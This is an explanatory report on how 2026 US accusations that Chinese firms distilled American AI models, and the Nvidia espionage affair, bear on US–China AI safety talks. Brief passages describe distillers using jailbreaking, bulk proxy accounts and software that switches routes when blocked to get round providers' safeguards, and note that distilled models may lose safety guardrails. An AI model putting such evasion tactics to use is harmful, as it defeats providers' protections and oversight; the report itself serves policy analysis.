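# How US accusations of Chinese AI theft affect US–China dialogue on AI safety

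## What counts as AI theft, and how the two countries talk about AI safety

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day and, in the same statement, called for closer cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). On 20 September Chinese and American officials who had met in New York to discuss trade also discussed AI, Xinhua reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a government dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)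 reprinted the White House text beside the Chinese version.

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Experts in both countries worry about some of the same dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. These dangers cross borders, which is the main argument for talks. American officials, AI companies and some safety advocates argue that frontier models need protection because China steals them. Observers disagree about whether that argument harms the talks, partly because people use "theft" for several different acts and "safety" for several different worries.

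### Four things that people call theft

| Act | What changes hands | Who would do it | Status in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | The numbers a model learns in training; whoever copies them has the model | Hackers, including state intelligence services, or an employee with access | Clear: the break-in is a crime, and secret weights can count as a trade secret |
| Taking trade secrets through insiders | Source code, training methods, hardware designs | An employee or contractor, for a rival firm or a foreign government | Clear in principle; the hard part is proof |
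| Distillation | A model's outputs, which another developer uses to train its own model | A rival developer, through ordinary or fraudulent accounts | Unsettled |
| Chip smuggling | Advanced AI chips, usually at full price or more | Resellers, brokers and shell companies | Clear: a breach of export controls, though the seller loses no property |

The most serious theft would be copying a model's weights, because the thief gets a finished model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. An insider who leaves with design documents gains less, since the knowledge in them is of little use without chips, data and people. US law already covers both acts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) lists the Economic Espionage Act, the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which together allow prosecution, civil suits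 and sanctions.

Smuggling differs from the rest of the group because it breaks US export controls without stealing from the chipmaker. These controls limit which advanced chips and related technology China can obtain. Beijing objects to the controls themselves, so the two governments could agree on every fact of a smuggling case and still disagree about who had done wrong. At the first government talks on AI, in 2024, the Chinese side protested against US restrictions on its AI sector, including chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

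Distillation, the act behind the September accusations, has the least certain legal position of the four. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without access to its weights. In the original technique, the "student" model learned from the "teacher" model's probabilities over all possible answers. Today, Sokhansanj explains, developers more often send a strong model many prompts and train on the replies, or use the strong model to grade a weaker one's work. American companies do this too, and Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. The two governments are not far apart on the technique itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "legitimate and useful" in research in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Chen and Li (2026)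 reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry described it as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

They differ in how the distiller gets access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and the agencies say that Chinese firms got around such limits through proxy services. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, finds that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller reached the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

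Most of the legal claims Sokhansanj considers fail. Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation does not copy, and an AI system's outputs lack the human author that copyright requires. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also considers infringement unlikely under existing law. Patent law is poorly suited to these cases, and the AI companies have not relied on it. A trade secret requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, but anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. A breach of the terms of service is usually easy to show, but calling every such breach theft would make the term far too broad.

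Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out a serious reply to the trade-secret point. In this argument, the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars in computing, and the owner releases it only through controlled access. Distillation then looks less like taking apart a purchased product and more like extracting what the owner held back. *Compulife Software v. Newman* is a partial precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim go forward over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could request individually. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

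Sokhansanj accepts that things would be different if distillers obtained a model's full non-public reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, the three agencies listed extracting "chain-of-thought" reasoning, which a model produces before its answer, among the Chinese firms' methods. The trade-secret argument becomes much stronger if the agencies mean reasoning that the companies hide from users, but changes little if they mean reasoning that a model writes out for anyone who asks.

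Sokhansanj considers a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an ordinary breach of terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. But a company that loses its access and returns under false names may violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to pass the login of a public website. A distiller may therefore break the law by the way it gains access, even if the training that follows is lawful.

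When US officials call distillation "theft", Chinese officials can answer that the technique is normal and quote American sources in support. They could not make that argument if the accusation were about copied model weights.

### Who talks to whom

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Only these talks can produce commitments in the governments' names, such as an agreement, a hotline or a statement by the two leaders. But each side sends the people who suit its own purpose. At the first US–China government meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

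Track II means unofficial talks among scholars, scientists, former officials and company staff. One of the longest-running Track II dialogues on AI and national security is between the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It has met for 14 rounds since October 2019 and has produced three reports on terminology alone, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part on the American side, says the dialogue produces ideas rather than policies. Governments can use some of the results or ignore them, he says, and they keep "total deniability". He adds that the work is done outside government partly because people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues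 and fifty-page studies.

Track 1.5 lies between the two. Officials join outside experts in a private capacity. They can hear an idea argued firsthand and hint at how their government would receive it, but nothing they say counts as a commitment.

Experts from the two countries usually first agree on what a problem is and what to call it. They then brief their own governments, and officials decide whether to put the idea on a formal agenda. The path from experts to officials may be shorter in China. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that academics fill Chinese government advisory bodies and that senior scientists often have more influence on policy than their American peers, whereas company executives tend to dominate the American debate.

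Unofficial dialogues can get a subject onto the official agenda, but they cannot make two governments want to discuss the same things about it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. The two governments still sent mismatched delegations. Ryan Hass, a former White House official and a member of the dialogue, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation.

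In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people active in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but the former officials were less hopeful about talks on nearly all of them. They gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive dialogue. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found the respondents largely through professional contacts, so the results are only indicative.

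Both official and unofficial talks often aim at a red line, an AI capability, behaviour or use that the parties agree not to allow. The standard example is the agreement in November 2024 between Xi and the then US president, Joe Biden, that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control. In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua calls this a clear red line, but argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so the two sides would still have to settle which uses to ban. The leaders also did not say what should happen after a breach. A year earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had gone further in a joint statement, calling for red lines that "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" that crosses them (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

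### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists generally use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents and catastrophes, and "AI security" to mean protecting against attackers and thieves. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). Sheehan warns that the word blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, also mixes the two meanings, with "safety" in its title and a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" as its first principle.

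According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), little of the Chinese agenda is about the dangers that worry American safety researchers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that some Western analysts took as a sign of consensus. Ten of the 17 also contributed to government standards published the following March. The standards require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and to update the set every month. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top.

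Other documents suggest that the Chinese government also worries about large-scale threats from AI. A 2024 Chinese standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin tells providers to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. When the Communist Party's leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, it listed it alongside food, drug and biological safety and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan takes this as a sign that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The evidence fits a government that worries about both these threats and political content, and that has no need to separate the two concerns because its language doesn't distinguish them.

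American and Chinese participants in a meeting can both say they are discussing AI safety while talking about different problems. A participant in several Track II exchanges reports in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and industry figures were still concerned mainly with American chip restrictions, the registration of models, content rules and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and future systems that escape control. Kimmel sees the same danger in formal agreements, which carry little weight if the signatories define the terms differently. Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI, for example, could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

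Washington calls the new government forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, but the difference is only in the name. The two announcements otherwise match almost phrase for phrase, and ChinaTechNews explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The breadth of *anquan* also matters for accusations of theft. American proposals to secure model weights against Chinese theft and to work with China on preventing a catastrophe can both be presented to a Chinese official as proposals about AI *anquan*. A reader who already suspects that safety is a cover for containment gets little help from the vocabulary in telling them apart.

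### Espionage framing

Espionage framing means presenting theft by China as the main reason for action on frontier AI, whether or not the accusation is true. A politician who defends a new law chiefly by pointing to Chinese theft is using this framing. A company can report a real break-in by Chinese hackers without using it, for example by going on to argue for better defences against criminals, insiders and every foreign intelligence service.

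Sokhansanj accepts that some Chinese developers appear to have gone well beyond ordinary practice and that the government should respond. But Sokhansanj would drop the language of theft and base the response on fraudulent access and any spread of dangerous capabilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe much the same conduct as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Whether an accusation is true is a separate question from whether stressing it harms dialogue.

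There are three main views of how the accusations affect dialogue. The first is that they damage it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, writing about rivalry in general rather than theft, argues that treating China only as a strategic competitor in AI leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. The second is that security and cooperation can proceed together. Kimmel argues that even if American complaints about distillation are fair, there are still risks that both countries would gain from reducing. The third is that other disputes matter more, above all the one over export controls, which the Carnegie Endowment says the Chinese delegation had come to Geneva to discuss.

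## US accusations of Chinese AI theft and the evidence for them

Nearly all American accusations against Chinese AI developers in 2026 concern distillation. The main exception, a spying affair around the chipmaker Nvidia, concerns trade secrets and diverted chips. None of the accusers publicly alleged that a Chinese company or agency had copied the weights of a frontier model, although that would be the most damaging theft.

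### From company complaints to a White House memo

American AI companies made the accusation in February 2026, before their government did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks on our models", according to PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI complained of similar campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security, a journal of national security law, reported that the distillers used fraudulent accounts and infrastructure built to avoid detection, and deliberately bypassed the companies' defences.

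A company can spot such a campaign in its own records, for example when hundreds of accounts that share payment details send systematic questions around the clock. Outsiders can't inspect those records. The records also don't cover what happens after an answer leaves the company's servers, so on their own they can't show which model was trained on the answers or how much it improved.

The US government endorsed the companies' complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate campaigns to distil leading American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaking" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to expose proprietary information. ASIS International's *U.S. Government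 Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the passage.

According to Axios, Kratsios warned that foreign developers could release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that they could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails concern political bias and have little to do with whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Washington, too, sometimes groups political content with dangerous capabilities.

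Kratsios cited information held by the US government as his evidence. PC Gamer reported that the White House said it would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. An Associated Press story carried by WYSU (2026) described the memo as a vow to crack down on foreign exploitation of American models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, published in a cybersecurity newsletter, Uren (2026) accepted that Chinese labs were stealing capabilities but doubted that the plan would frighten them.

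### The charge against Moonshot

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned of possible sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had illegal access to advanced American chips, and there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot denied the distillation accusation and attributed K3 to its own innovations.

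Reuters reported the officials' accusation but no evidence for it. A charge about one model is harder to prove than a charge about accounts, because even if Anthropic could trace suspicious accounts to Moonshot, it would still need to show that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers. Similar outputs from the two models wouldn't prove this, because developers also train on public text, which now contains a lot of AI writing.

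The threat of sanctions covered allegations of both intellectual property theft and export control violations, and Moonshot could be guilty of only one.

American officials were more careful in private. The same month, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against actual theft.

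### The September advisory

The joint advisory of 8 September is more detailed than the earlier accusations. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say these six companies together extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning and specialised functions to train its R1 and V3 models, and that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

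According to the agencies, Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their teams. They send other requests through the American companies' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems hide who the user is. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" get around the rules that bar Chinese users. The agencies say the developers' software switches to another route when an American company blocks one, and checks the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

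American AI companies could confirm much of this from their own records, but they are less able to confirm the agencies' larger claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Billions of tokens is little compared with the trillions used in a frontier model's initial training, but a lot compared with the sets of worked examples used afterwards to teach a model to reason or write code, which is where the agencies say DeepSeek concentrated its efforts. Distillation on this scale could therefore have had a large effect on certain skills, but the total doesn't show that the Chinese models depend mainly on American ones.

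The agencies add that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They judge that the government probably knew what the companies were doing, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed or supported them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that Washington was accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models "illegally", but the agencies' own summary refers to unauthorised access and broken terms of use.

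The agencies recommended defences for American companies and threatened no punishment in the summary. Chen and Li reported that China's commerce ministry nevertheless promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. On the day of the advisory, Bessent used the same accusation to reassure an audience in Dallas, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News. The agencies had warned of a threat to American leadership. Both they and Bessent can be right if distillation lets Chinese companies follow closely but not overtake, in which case the danger is that the American lead will shrink.

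### What Chinese documents show

In two reviews, Reuters reporters searched the writings of Chinese researchers, companies and officials for evidence that did not come from American companies or intelligence agencies.

The first review, published at the start of August, covered more than 80 academic papers and patents from military and security-linked institutions. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the papers and added about two dozen cases, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

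One paper came from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write training examples for a system that sorts social media posts for monitoring and moderation.

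These cases show that military-linked researchers used American models for their own systems. Other cases in the review are weaker evidence. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for recognising targets at sea. This is an ordinary engineering use of distillation, and Reuters does not mention an American model as the teacher in either case. Military papers on distillation therefore can't all be counted as evidence of taking something from American companies.

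Cheung makes the stronger claim that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. The two cases with a named American model involve code summaries and sample text, so the support for this claim must come from other papers. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also modest compared with the frontier systems in the September advisory. However, a review of published work would miss classified projects, where a military would be most likely to put its best work.

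For the second review, in November, Reuters read more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into Chinese industry. Companies had written software to automate distillation, and specialist staff prepared training material for smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and reuse it many times.

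The papers describe the process openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. In April 2025, an Alibaba team reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring that material before training smaller Qwen models on it. A February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents.

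People who believe they are stealing don't usually publish their methods, so the researchers may have seen nothing wrong in what they did, or expected no consequences. A few of these projects may have broken OpenAI's terms of use. But the documents give little support to the advisory's more serious allegations of false identities and evasion, which nobody would be likely to describe in a journal.

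Reuters also reported that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' claim that the government was probably aware of the practice, but is far from enough to show that Beijing organised the campaigns.

It is still unclear how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Measuring the effect properly would require training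 the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies could do.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adopted the stronger version of the claim in a joint report dated 20 November. It concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. It recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction". Some of the supporting material is in a classified annex, so the public can't assess all of it.

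### The allegations around Nvidia

On 29 October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. It also reported that she had been in contact with China's top intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, and had given it information. The newspaper later described a memo, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, on her contacts with the agency, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026).

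The allegations involve passing Nvidia's secrets to China and sending its chips there. Alice Huang helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. In late November, intelligence officials told congressional staff that they still did not fully understand her role, according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying?* reports that officials also told staff they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang, though she had stayed in contact with it during the relationship.

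Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies wrongdoing. On 1 December he told the chairs of two House committees that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy or that he had ever given her confidential information. He also said that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them to China, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) covers his statement most fully. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026) reports that lawmakers found him evasive, and Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reports that some accused him of deliberately ignoring security risks. The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted his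 testimony, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026).

US officials have given conflicting accounts of the espionage accusation against Alice Huang. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an interest in the answer, reported that the FBI had found no intelligence showing that she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. It added that the CIA had seen no clear sign that she held or passed on sensitive national security information, and that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. On 5 December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, "broadly confirmed" ties between her and Chinese intelligence, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

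These positions can be reconciled, since a person can have contacts with an intelligence service without working for it or handing over secrets. Ratcliffe also claimed less than the headlines suggested. Asked directly about her alleged links to the ministry, he replied that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the country's intelligence services. That reasoning applies to every Chinese citizen, including scientists who attend AI safety conferences, so it is a reason for caution but not evidence of what any one person did.

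Nvidia faced the most immediate consequences. Jensen Huang stepped down on 12 November, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. According to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the board said that input from the US government had made it confident that he posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, but that Trump wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export controls. As of early December, nobody had publicly established that Alice Huang stole a trade secret or that Megaspeed diverted chips. Even proof of both would not show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot distilled an American model.

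### Who makes the accusations, and why

Security officials have reasons unrelated to company profits for raising the subject. Just Security argues that the US government has an interest in keeping extracted capabilities from the Chinese military and intelligence services, which can obtain civilian technology through China's policy of military-civil fusion. The August review gives this argument some support, because the army unit and the weapons-linked university used American models' outputs directly rather than through a Chinese AI company.

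OpenAI and Anthropic have money at stake as well as security concerns. CTV News reported that Chinese models account for about 60 per cent of the tokens that US companies use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied in Washington against these cheaper models, arguing that the models could undermine their business. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the administration could create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models to discourage American firms from using them. That would protect OpenAI's sales even against Chinese models that were not made by distillation.

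David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected to this campaign in July, while Bessent, a senior member of the same administration, was threatening sanctions over Kimi K3. Sacks wrote that the leading American labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". He thought the United States would keep winning as long as it did not hold itself back with unnecessary rules.

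The objection is strongest against the proposed remedy. Restrictions on open-weight models would also harm Chinese developers who had not distilled anything, and the American businesses that use their models. The House committee itself found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. But Anthropic's accusation can be true even if it helps the company sell more subscriptions. That commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent check of whether its records show thousands of false accounts extracting answers from Claude.

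Distillation also raises a safety concern. Anthropic told Reuters that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards, leaving sensitive capabilities in models Anthropic doesn't control. If so, people outside China have reason to worry too, especially when the developer publishes the distilled model's weights. The concern isn't specific to Chinese developers, since a careless American distiller could cause the same problem.

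Safety advocates who want the law to require better security at AI companies may have a tactical reason to stress Chinese theft, because this argument can appeal to politicians who would reject the same rules if they were presented as safety regulation. But the public evidence does little to support such rules, which mainly protect model weights through measures such as locked-down servers, limits on staff access and defences against hackers. A company could adopt all of these and still lose capabilities to distillers, who use its models as paying customers. Stopping them takes identity checks, monitoring for unusual use and cooperation among the companies that resell access. The main reason to protect weights is what a thief could do with them in future, and this applies to criminals and other governments as much as to China.

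## The case that the accusations damage safety dialogue

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries risked "a cycle of escalation" that could undermine the dialogue they had just agreed to restart. Xiao gave this warning five days before the three US agencies issued their advisory.

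She begins with signs of agreement. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and in July Xi made safety one of the four themes of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. But distrust grew over the same months. After Bessent threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

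Xiao thinks the main obstacles to progress are political, because experts already discuss many of the technical questions in Track II meetings. She asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and to stop treating every development in AI as a move in a strategic rivalry. She also wants them to protect meetings between researchers, which she says have become harder to arrange. Experts need to compare methods and disagree openly without worrying that attending will damage their reputation, cause trouble for their employer or make later travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

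Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* addressed the theft charge on 23 April, the day of the White House memo on distillation. It was partly a response to a House Select Committee report called "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao wrote that beliefs like those in the report lead Americans to see Chinese progress as a security problem, whether or not the evidence fully supports them. In her view, safety then merges with national security, and a few large American companies decide who gets access to advanced AI. She worried that security narratives become "tools of exclusion", but she thought the trend made dialogue on military AI and infrastructure more urgent as well as more difficult.

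Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters in July that Chinese retaliation "has the potential to scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the September meeting between Xi and Trump, according to CTV News. He thought the outcome depended on how many Chinese companies Washington targeted and how it punished them. Beijing was already considering whether to limit foreign users' access to Chinese models. Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, told Reuters that cooperation could ideally produce common standards for testing models before release and red lines for the most advanced open models.

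When the Nvidia affair broke, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that it had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, calls this view the conventional wisdom but disagrees with it.

### How an accusation could lead to failed talks

Together, these warnings imply five steps leading from an accusation to a failed dialogue. Each step would leave evidence, but other causes could produce the same evidence.

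| Step | What one would observe if it were true | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations lead to sanctions and retaliation | US penalties that cite theft, then Chinese measures that cite the penalties | Older disputes over trade and chips |
| Chinese participants infer that "safety" is a means of containment | Chinese experts reject safety proposals because they come from Americans | Export controls, or exclusion from Western safety bodies |
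| Contact becomes risky for individuals | Cancelled trips, refused meetings, public attacks on people who attend | General official caution about foreign contacts |
| Technical exchange comes to look like leakage | Companies keep engineers away, or let them discuss only general principles | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| Grievances fill the agenda | Officials spend the talks on theft and sanctions, and safety proposals get no follow-up | Poor preparation, or a dispute over chips |

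The accusations can damage dialogue even if only some of these steps happen. A scientist might turn down an invitation because of a headline, even without sanctions, and a single quarrel can take up a two-day meeting.

There is good evidence that accusations lead to demands for penalties. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) traces Washington's response to the distillation charge. In its February complaint, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude and also argued for export controls on AI chips. On 22 April, the day before the White House memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export-control bills by wide margins, including a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The same day, a Senate committee held a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing". The State Department then told its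 diplomats around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments.

By July, Bessent was threatening sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). China responded more sharply to this than to new American tariffs, which drew only a subdued protest, Semafor reported. Beijing was also considering its own technology restrictions and curbs on Western purchases of Chinese firms, Semafor wrote, citing the Financial Times. But most of these were threats, which governments can withdraw before talks begin. Some of the American bills also dealt with chips and chipmaking equipment, which Congress had wanted to restrict for years.

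The Frontier Model Forum shows why Chinese participants might conclude that "safety" is a means of containment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to advance safety research on frontier models. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese distillers. A Fudan University analysis points out that this was not part of the forum's stated purpose. A Chinese engineer who hears a safety proposal from one of these companies now has a specific reason to ask whom it is meant to keep out. The Fudan analysis also objects to "security red lines" that one side defines alone, although participants in many of the dialogues are trying to agree on red lines.

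However, suspicion of American motives doesn't always extend to the subject of safety. MacCarthy describes a new report on frontier AI from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which has links to China's internet regulator. The report uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments, and MacCarthy takes it as a sign that China is ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI as well as content. Xiao believes that Washington uses security to exclude competitors, but also that frontier AI is dangerous. Complaints about American motives are therefore weak evidence of damage to dialogue. It would be much stronger evidence if Chinese experts refused to discuss a safety test because an American company had designed it.

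Contact between the two countries has drawn criticism in the US, and some Chinese companies have avoided it. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A senator can ignore such criticism more easily than a junior researcher who depends on government grants. In July, China's biggest technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that analysts saw this as a sign that Beijing is becoming more selective about AI diplomacy.

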